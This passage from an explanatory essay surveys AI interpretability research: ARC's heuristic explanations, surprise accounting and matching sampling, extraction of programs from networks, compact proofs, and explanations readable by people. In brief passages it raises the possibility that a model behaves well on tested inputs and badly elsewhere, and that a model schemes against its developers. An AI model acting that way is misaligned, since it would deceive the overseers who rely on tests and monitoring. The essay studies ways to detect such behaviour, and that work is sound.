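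Sampling can measure that probability, but an event of probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ runs on average to appear even once. Some dangerous inputs will never turn up in a sample. ARC's example is a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers can't include those factors in a test, but someone who worked them out later could give them to the model.

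To show how structure helps, ARC supposes that the detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose also that researchers know enough about the model and its inputs to tell that the conditions are independent, and that each holds one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Finding this out by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about a million runs, or about three million in total.

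This method works only if the conditions are independent. If the same rare inputs trigger all three, a catastrophe happens one time in a million, a trillion times more often than estimated. Someone who counted each condition separately wouldn't notice the error. An estimate based on structure can therefore be far better or far worse than one based on sampling, depending on whether the knowledge of that structure is correct and complete.

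A person can easily understand three independent conditions. ARC says it believes real networks won't be so simple, but gives little argument for this. If ARC is wrong and people can understand the structure of real networks, its method could still work, but there would be less reason to give up readable explanations to use it.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the kind of explanation ARC wants, a *heuristic explanation*. Such an explanation gives a best guess about a system's behaviour, based on any structure that someone has pointed out and a default assumption that there is no other structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, but if we treat the digits as random, our best guess is that one in ten is a 0.

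A small logic circuit shows how the guess changes. Take three inputs that are each true half the time, and the expression

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If the brackets are independent, the whole expression is true $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$ of the time. But $x_2$ appears in both. Once someone points this out, the estimate rises to $1/8$, the chance that all three inputs are true, which is the right answer.

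A heuristic explanation is thus *defeasible*, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusion. A valid proof doesn't have this weakness, but it has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, and ARC thinks that makes proofs about large networks unworkable.

ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason heuristically. In one image-recognition network, a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later curve-detecting neuron. Researchers explain the later neuron by the earlier one, assuming without proof that no other neuron cancels the signal. This is reasonable, but such assumptions can fail. In GPT-2's name circuit, for example, two attention heads make the right answer less likely.

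An algorithm can apply the same kind of reasoning to a whole network. The simplest method, *mean propagation*, estimates each unit's average value, layer by layer, as if the units were independent. *Covariance propagation* also tracks how each pair of units varies together. A layer with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, and there may not be time to track them all. The explanation could then be a list of the pairs worth tracking, perhaps with some groups of three units whose joint behaviour matters. The list might contain millions of entries that mean nothing to a person, but it would make the algorithm's estimate more accurate.

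### Counting surprise

A program that searches for explanations needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones, and it can't ask whether they make sense to it. ARC's proposal is *surprise accounting*, which measures how surprising a behaviour remains once we have the explanation, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

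Both terms are in bits. An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts about the system that the explanation relies on but gives no reason for.

ARC works through an example with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ combinations of inputs, which needs explaining because the gates look random.

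**With no explanation**, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input. Each TRUE therefore carries one bit of surprise, and the total is 256 bits.

**The final gate.** The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing that it is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit. Each TRUE now carries only $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits, so the total is

$$1 + 256 \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 107.25$$

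Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, there is always a NOT gate on exactly one of the two connections. In the seven later pairs, either both connections have one or neither does. Recording this takes 15 bits, one for each pair, which brings the total for the explanation to 16 bits.

The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. Where the inputs enter, corresponding signals are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. We haven't yet noticed any pattern in the AND and OR gates, so we treat them as random, and on average each layer of random gates halves the correlation. After three layers, the two signals that reach the final gate have a correlation of −0.125. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are false. That is now slightly less likely, and the chance of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. The new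 total is

$$16 + 256 \log_2(1/0.78125) \approx 107.17$$

**The AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which adds 7 bits. By a standard rule of logic, swapping the gates and negating the inputs turns an expression into its opposite. Exactly one half is therefore true for any input, so the final OR must output TRUE. This leaves no further surprise to count, and the total is 23 bits.

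| Structure noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Because the total measures detail and accuracy in the same units, a search can minimise it. Adding a fact to the explanation is worthwhile only if the fact reduces surprise by more than it adds in detail. ARC suggests starting with a general form of explanation that contains many adjustable numbers, then adjusting them to lower the total by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks.

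The example also shows how such a search could get stuck. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and removes 15.08, so by itself it saves only 0.08 bits, but the later drop to 23 bits depends on it. A program that adds one fact at a time and requires a clear gain at each step would stop at 107.25 bits. The greedy circuit searches that keep one of two equal parts and discard the other make the same kind of mistake.

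The score does not depend on readability. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a table of those facts may be the best available explanation, and ARC accepts the table unless another explanation has a lower total. The 23-bit explanation is short, readable and a complete proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general. ARC knew that this circuit had a neat explanation because it built the circuit by writing the top half at random and copying its opposite into the bottom half, but nobody can be sure that a trained network has one.

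### Matching sampling

Surprise accounting measures how well an explanation accounts for a behaviour. In 2025 ARC added a practical standard. An algorithm given a good explanation should estimate a network's behaviour at least as well as sampling does in the same computing time. ARC calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*.

Let $M_\theta$ be a network with architecture $M$ and parameters $\theta$. It takes an input $x$ and returns a number, which could be the detector's classification of the output as catastrophic or not. We want the average of that number over random inputs, $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$. An estimator $G_M$ takes the parameters $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that sets how accurate the estimate must be.

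In its first version, the principle holds that every architecture has an estimator $G_M$ that works for all parameters $\theta$, provided it gets a suitable explanation $\pi$. The explanation may be at most a constant number of times as long as $\theta$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, three conditions must hold:

- **Time.** $G_M$ runs in time $O\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$, meaning at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
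- **Error.** $\left(G_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$, where $\text{Var}$ is the variance, a measure of how much the output varies from input to input.
- **Method.** $G_M$ is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The limits on time and error match what sampling achieves. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, sampling runs the network on 10,000 random inputs and averages the outputs. If the output is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the variance is 1/4 and the typical error is 0.005. The estimator has to do at least as well in about the same time.

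This version has a loophole. The explanation could simply contain the right average, and the estimator could copy it out, which would satisfy the limits on time and error without explaining anything. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input $c$, called the context. The explanation is fixed before anyone draws $c$ at random, and the estimator then has to work out the average for that particular $c$. The condition on error becomes

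$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right]$$

If $c$ is 100 bits long, there are about $10^{30}$ possible contexts. An explanation about as long as the network can't store a separate answer for each one, so it has to contain information that helps with contexts in general. ARC requires accuracy only on average over $c$, because a particular $c$ could encode a complicated program, and an explanation written before $c$ was chosen would contain nothing about that program.

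ARC hasn't proved the principle, but it gives an example of why it finds the principle plausible. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs can detect the difference. ARC reasons that if the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must be responsible for it.

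One possibility is that several gates share inputs, as in the expression with $x_2$ in both brackets. An explanation can record this, and the estimator can then correct its answer without running the circuit. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so the explanation only needs to record that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

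The second circuit also shows why ARC promises only to match sampling. If there is only time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. This is only somewhat better than sampling. Much of what remains is random, and no explanation could shorten the work.

ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, and that trained networks have such structure. This doesn't follow from the principle, which sets only a minimum standard for all networks. ARC has compared its estimators with sampling mainly on networks with random weights, which have little structure to exploit.

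### What "mechanistic" means

Sampling itself meets the limit on time and, on average, the limit on error, so the matching sampling principle would be trivially true if it didn't require the estimator to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement that someone could prove or refute. ARC acknowledges this and says its researchers agree well enough about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work.

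The idea is clearest in a case where a mechanistic estimator does badly. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 and contains nothing else of use. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who was sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. ARC wants the estimator to return

$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

With $n = 20$, that is about 0.0001. The estimator counts the 100 results it has and keeps the original guess of 0 for every other input, because it has no structural evidence that those inputs resemble the ones it checked. If the network does return 1 every time, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists. But the estimator may not answer 1 until it receives that explanation.

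ARC adopts this rule, even though anyone who saw 100 ones in a row would expect another, because training rewards a model for looking good on the inputs that people check. A method that assumes a model behaves the same outside tests would fail on one that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. In June 2026 an ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, stated the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they do so in general.

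The rule still allows some use of randomness and data. An estimator may examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest. It may also use samples to estimate facts about the world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, because analysing the network can't reveal them. The researcher justifies this by arguing that training may have shaped a model to fool us, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. This argument is practical, and it leaves the boundary between the model and its data to judgement.

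### Counting prime factors

The same researcher illustrated the rule with a problem from number theory. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if the number $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. For instance, $10 = 2 \times 5$ gives $+1$ and $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ gives $-1$. The task is to estimate the average over all numbers up to $2^{30}$, which is about a billion:

$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i)$$

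Both methods can begin by computing $\lambda$ for $m$ of the numbers and adding up the results. Sampling then estimates $S$ by dividing the sum by $m$, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by $2^{30}$. The mechanistic estimator assumes that $\lambda$ averages zero and that its values are unrelated, so its estimate for each uncomputed value stays at zero.

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with $+1$ and 480 with $-1$, so the values sum to 40. Sampling gives 0.04, and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. If the signs behave like coin tosses, $S$ will typically be about 0.00003 away from zero. The mechanistic estimate will then be off by about that much, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times more. But if one sign of $\lambda$ were more common than the other, the mechanistic estimate would miss the imbalance, while sampling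 might detect it.

Mathematicians had already proved that $\lambda$ averages zero in the long run. In June 2026, nobody had yet proved the assumption that its values are unrelated, but ARC noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct.

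The Riemann hypothesis implies that, over long ranges, the sum of the values of $\lambda$ grows little faster than a sum of random signs would, which is enough to justify starting from an estimate of zero. The values still aren't independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so $\lambda(2i)$ is always $-\lambda(i)$. Someone could point out this rule to the estimator, which could then often fill in a second value for each one it computes.

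Software also accepted Alpöge's proof before people understood it. In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain its new ideas. But unlike checking a proof, checking the arithmetic in a heuristic explanation doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true, because the explanation may have left out some structure that would change the answer.

### What ARC still needs

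ARC's programme assumes that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. If a good heuristic argument gives the wrong answer, ARC expects that a better one exists and would account for the error. One failed estimate can't refute this assumption, because researchers may not have found the right structure yet. Repeated failure on simple problems would be better evidence against it.

So far there are few such problems to learn from. ARC has working estimators for some random systems, but it doesn't know in what form to write down the structure of a trained network. In June 2026 its best guess was some kind of compression, because anything with structure has a shorter description than something random of the same size. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero learned without any human games, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough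 to reproduce its weights. But recovering the weights from that description means repeating the training, so an explanation might also need a series of longer programs that run faster. The ARC researcher called these thoughts half-baked and said that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The researcher also wrote that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

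Even with a suitable format, the search might explain the wrong things. A critic argued in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that training is easier than searching for explanations, because training can devote a network's capacity to whatever improves performance. A search for explanations would have to account for scheming, meaning a model's hidden plans against its developers, even when the scheming doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

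Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes its plan as two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind, such as billiard balls that gather on one side of a simulated table. This record is encouraging, but it consists of problems that people could work on by hand, and a model with trillions of parameters is far larger than any of them.

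The other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians both found and explained their surprising results by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviours, so Christiano hopes it can find the explanations too, once researchers know how to set up the search. He puts the odds of this below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

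## The view that mechanisms should be turned into programs and proofs

ARC settles for a best guess because it thinks nobody will be able to prove much about a large network. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) conclude instead, in *Provably safe systems*, that people should stop running powerful networks whose behaviour nobody can prove. In their proposal, AI systems extract the algorithm a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a specification. People then run the code instead of the network. They don't have to understand the code or the proof, as long as they can trust a short program that checks the proof.

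### Why a short checker could be enough

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker tests each step in order. The work grows in proportion to the length of the proof and requires no knowledge of the subject. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a Python program of only 300 lines that checks proofs in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics.

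Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If a proof were a string of 100 zeros and ones, there would be $2^{100}$ candidates, or about $10^{30}$. A prover that could split the problem into two halves and solve them separately would have to search only $2^{50} + 2^{50}$ candidates, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to become good at this kind of splitting.

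A correct checker rejects any proof that contains an invalid step, even if a hostile AI system wrote it, but heuristic explanations don't have this protection.

The checker can confirm only that the code meets the specification, though, so a proof gives no protection against a harm that the specification leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification with help from AI. They think it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they put off harder requirements, such as not driving humanity extinct.

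They also argue that people would lose little by giving up the network. Networks are good at learning because gradient descent can improve them in small steps, but once a network has found a good algorithm, other software could run it just as efficiently. This is true only if the network contains an algorithm of manageable size. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" to verify easily, so the plan depends on whether a machine can extract something cleaner.

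### From a network to a Python program

Tegmark and others tested the idea on small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which turns a recurrent neural network into Python code without human help. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next:

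$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current input, $h_i$ the hidden state and $y_i$ the output. MIPS works as follows:

1. **Train.** It searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. **Simplify.** Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, one can stretch or rotate the hidden state and undo the change wherever the network reads it. MIPS uses this freedom to find a version with simpler weights, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
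3. **Find the states.** It runs the network on many inputs and groups the hidden states into clusters. If there are only a few clusters, the network behaves like a *finite-state machine*, a device with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. MIPS then labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers. Hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, are all $1.5k + 0.2$ for a whole number $k$, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
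4. **Fit formulas.** It looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.
5. **Write the program.** It puts the formulas into a Python loop.

For a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is the number of combinations of two bits. MIPS found that one bit held the output digit $a$ and the other held the carry $b$. With $c$ and $d$ as the two incoming digits, its formulas were

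$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = [\,b + c + d > 1\,]$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds. This is the method children learn at school: write down a digit and carry the one. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones nobody had tested. They did this part by hand. The proof is about the program, and nobody proved that the network would agree with it on every input, but that doesn't matter if people run the program.

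MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks on which the trained network reached 100% accuracy, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to extract an algorithm that the network had learned. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks when given examples of inputs and outputs, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Current models write far better code, so the comparison is interesting mainly because MIPS had no human-written programs to learn from.

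The failures that Michaud and colleagues describe all happened because the hidden states didn't form a clean, discrete set. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no exact formula fitted it, although a person could still see the pattern. In others, such as those that report the most frequent digit, the network tracked a continuous quantity. Even a small network can evidently have an untidy mechanism. ARC's *AlgZoo* collects recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as hard test cases for attempts to understand networks fully.

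MIPS can also produce a program that is correct but hard to read. Without the simplification step, its program for summing the last five numbers used constants such as 198 and 483. With that step, the program stored five numbers and added them. A verifier could in principle approve either program, since both compute the same sums.

### Extracting programs from transformers

Attention lets a transformer use information from every earlier position, so its memory isn't a small set of states. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) therefore extract programs in a version of RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They first rewrite the whole network as a program with a separate variable for each path that information can take. This program is exactly equivalent to the network if a linear step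 can replace the network's rescaling of its activations.

For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first program had 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then pruned it with trainable gates, much as edge pruning does with circuits, and replaced the remaining parts with standard operations where they could. This left three lines that count how often each character occurs and favour the most common one. The program covers strings of any length the model accepts, whereas a circuit usually describes inputs of one length and form.

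The method mostly worked on models that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of 11 algorithmic tasks and for 14 formal languages, some models still worked on the longer inputs. The method extracted programs from such models for all eight tasks and nine of the 14 languages. It failed on all six tasks and languages where no model handled longer inputs well. Those models may rely on many special cases that no short program can describe.

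An extraction counts as successful here if the program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. Because the two could differ on the rest, proving something about the program would not prove it about the model. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a simple program could express a whole language model, though it might express parts of one.

### Compact proofs

The alternative is to keep the original network and use knowledge of its mechanism to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

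The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. Given 10, 20, 31 and 30, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so it copies 31 most strongly.

Each proof shows that a model's accuracy is at least some number $b$. The first part is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this kind. The second part is a record of that calculation on one model's weights. This record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations.

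The most obvious proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, nearly 17 million. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the model must be right on the input 10, 20, 50, 5 if it is right on every simpler version that keeps the 50 and the final 5 but replaces the other two numbers with only 10s or only 20s (or with copies of 50 or 5). The proof then has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs group many of these cases and assume the worst case for each group.

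Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on every model. These are some of the averages:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group cases together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Understanding the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened its guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step made the proof only 16 times shorter and weakened the guarantee by 25 points.

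The trick in the last row recovers accuracy that a proof loses by bounding related terms separately. Suppose a proof must bound the sum of two terms that depend on the same unknown $y$. The first is $-5$ when $y = 0$ and $+5$ when $y = 1$, and the second is the reverse, so the sum is always 0. Bounding each term separately gives a minimum of $-5$ for each, so the proof establishes only that the sum is at least $-10$, a value that would require $y$ to be 0 and 1 at once. The trick moves the part of the second term that depends on $y$ into the first before taking the worst case. In the real models, it doubled the proved accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

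A proof also tests the explanation it uses. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got better bounds for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports a sharper difference among 100 small networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on one explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing above 0% for the rest. On inspection, many networks in the second group did not fit the explanation.

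### Errors that add up

A correct explanation can still give a poor bound. ARC's main objection to proofs is that they must account for every interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour being explained. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for each.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a model with one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and each matrix is a simple pattern plus a small remainder. The remainders do little harm in practice, but nobody knows a short reason why, so a proof that treats each matrix separately must assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. Slides on this work from the Topos Institute (2024) give an example in which the true value is about 1.8 and the bound built matrix by matrix is about 97.

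More layers make the problem worse. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, states a general bound on how far a network $F$ can differ from a version $\hat{F}$ with an approximation in place of each layer:

$$\|\hat{F}(x) - F(x)\| \le \sum_{i} \Big( \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j \Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest error in layer $i$, and $L_j$ is the most that layer $j$ can magnify a difference in its input. If each of ten layers has an error of 0.01 and can double a difference, the bound is 10.23, about a thousand times the error in one layer. The actual difference may be tiny, because the errors rarely all add up in the same direction.

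Andric used the proof assistant Lean to check this theorem, but Lean can't check whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real model. The theorem requires error limits that hold for every input, while *BlockCert* measures errors on a sample of prompts. Its "extracted" layers are also copies with the original weights, so their small errors show only that the copying worked.

MLPs raise the same difficulty. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its MLP approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. This let them bound the approximation's error without running the network on every input. The bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70, where anything below 1 is informative, but the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The bounds were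 much larger because gaps between rectangles partly cancel overlaps elsewhere, and the researchers didn't know how to account for that efficiently.

ARC thinks this difficulty is fundamental, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Physicists can explain why a gas spreads through a room by assuming that its molecules aren't coordinated, but proving it from a formal model is harder. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors in a network don't build up.

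ARC estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to the model that outputs the largest number. The estimate roughly follows the proof in the second row of the table, and ARC reports that it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds do. The comparison isn't exact, because Wu estimated the average probability that the model gives the right answer when all the numbers are different, whereas the proofs bound how often its top answer is right across all inputs. An estimate can also be too high, unlike a valid lower bound, so an estimate of 99% accuracy doesn't guarantee even 90%.

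### What better proof-writers would change

Tegmark and Omohundro counted on AI becoming much better at finding proofs, and it has. For example, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. A system that can help write such a proof could probably write the mathematical half of a compact proof and invent strategies beyond the 102 that Gross and colleagues tried.

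Automating the search for proofs couldn't shorten a proof that has to be long. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, something can violate it, because a computer has finitely many states. In principle, checking every case would settle any such property. But Gross and colleagues could feasibly do this only for inputs of at most four numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ inputs. If a proof covered them one by one, a checker that takes time in proportion to the proof's length would never finish.

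Better proof-writers will therefore help most when errors cancel for a short reason that nobody has found yet. If the errors in a large network cancel only by chance, there may be no proof that is both short and tight.

### Proving smaller claims

Much of the work in 2026 asks for less than a guarantee about a whole network on all inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit matches its network throughout a region $Z$ of inputs. They give the network $f_G$ and the circuit $f_C$ the same input and use an existing verification program to show that

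$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

A search that removes parts one by one can apply this test before each removal. On four sets of images, only 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits from an ordinary search stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the circuits from the new search did, and they were only slightly larger. But the new search took between 3 and 50 minutes for each circuit, while the ordinary search took less than a second.

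Which circuits pass depends on the size of the region. Take the toy network used earlier, $\min(1, a+b) + 0.3c + 0.01d$, with a tolerance of 0.1. If the region contains only inputs between 0.95 and 1, a circuit with just $b$ and $c$ passes, and $a$ seems to play no part. If it contains all inputs between 0 and 1, that circuit fails at $a = 1$, $b = 0$, and only circuits with $a$, $b$ and $c$ pass. A proof over a wide region can correct a mistake that greedy searches make. Hadad and colleagues used regions around sample images. They worked with small vision networks because verification programs can't yet handle the largest models.

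For language models, the regions are smaller than a change of one word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two heads in GPT-2's name circuit that earlier researchers had classed together as detectors of repeated names. They tried to prove that each head's main target would stay the same if every number representing the input tokens changed by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. By their calibration, even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are just 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Researchers can therefore guarantee more about the first head, though the missing proofs don't show that the second head's target would change.

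Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, also changes the network. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 with simpler mathematical functions, removed its rescaling steps, and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. In a much smaller model, installing a program hadn't been enough, because ordinary retraining restored the right behaviour by bypassing the program. In the larger model, Somani therefore froze everything except the parts that carry a program's output, so that retraining couldn't create a new bypass.

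The resulting circuit has three connections and decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark. In 67 seconds, a solver proved that the circuit chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to the final activations wouldn't alter its choice. The proof covers the rebuilt model on those prompts, not the original model or other text. Somani also tried to find an exact circuit for closing square and curly brackets, a task that requires the same algorithm with different symbols. That circuit needed all 144 of the model's attention heads.

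## The view that explanations must stay readable by people

Proofs cover only what someone wrote into the specification, and ARC's estimates cover only what a detector labels catastrophic, so both plans require people to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers who want readable explanations think people often can't know what to look for until they have seen what the network is doing.

### Why people might need to read explanations

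*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez from January 2026, gives the example of a family doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis. The explanation shows that the model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different, and rejects the assumption. A specification would have had to anticipate this patient to catch the problem. A test of average accuracy might also miss it, because the assumption is sound for most people.

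People who read explanations can also notice things that nobody was measuring. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that describes activations in English, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write that they can hardly imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation.

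Someone also has to decide whether to release the model or treat the patient, and may have to defend that decision to the people it affects. If all they have is a number from a program that nobody can follow, they can't tell whether the program covered the right risks. This argument has limits, since doctors rely on blood tests without knowing the chemistry. But other people do know the chemistry, and laboratories have compared test results with what happened to patients. With an unreadable explanation, there would be no experts who understood it, and nobody could check its estimates of very rare behaviour against experience.

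On this view, programs should examine most of a network's parts and write down what they find, so that a few people can oversee far more of the network without examining every part themselves. GPT-2 small alone has 36,864 neurons in its MLPs.

### Explain, simulate, score

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, uses a loop with three steps:

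1. **Explain.** The language model GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short label.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 gets the label and a passage without the activations, and guesses the activation on each token.
3. **Score.** A program compares the guesses with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the guess, and a bar marks an average, then

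$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

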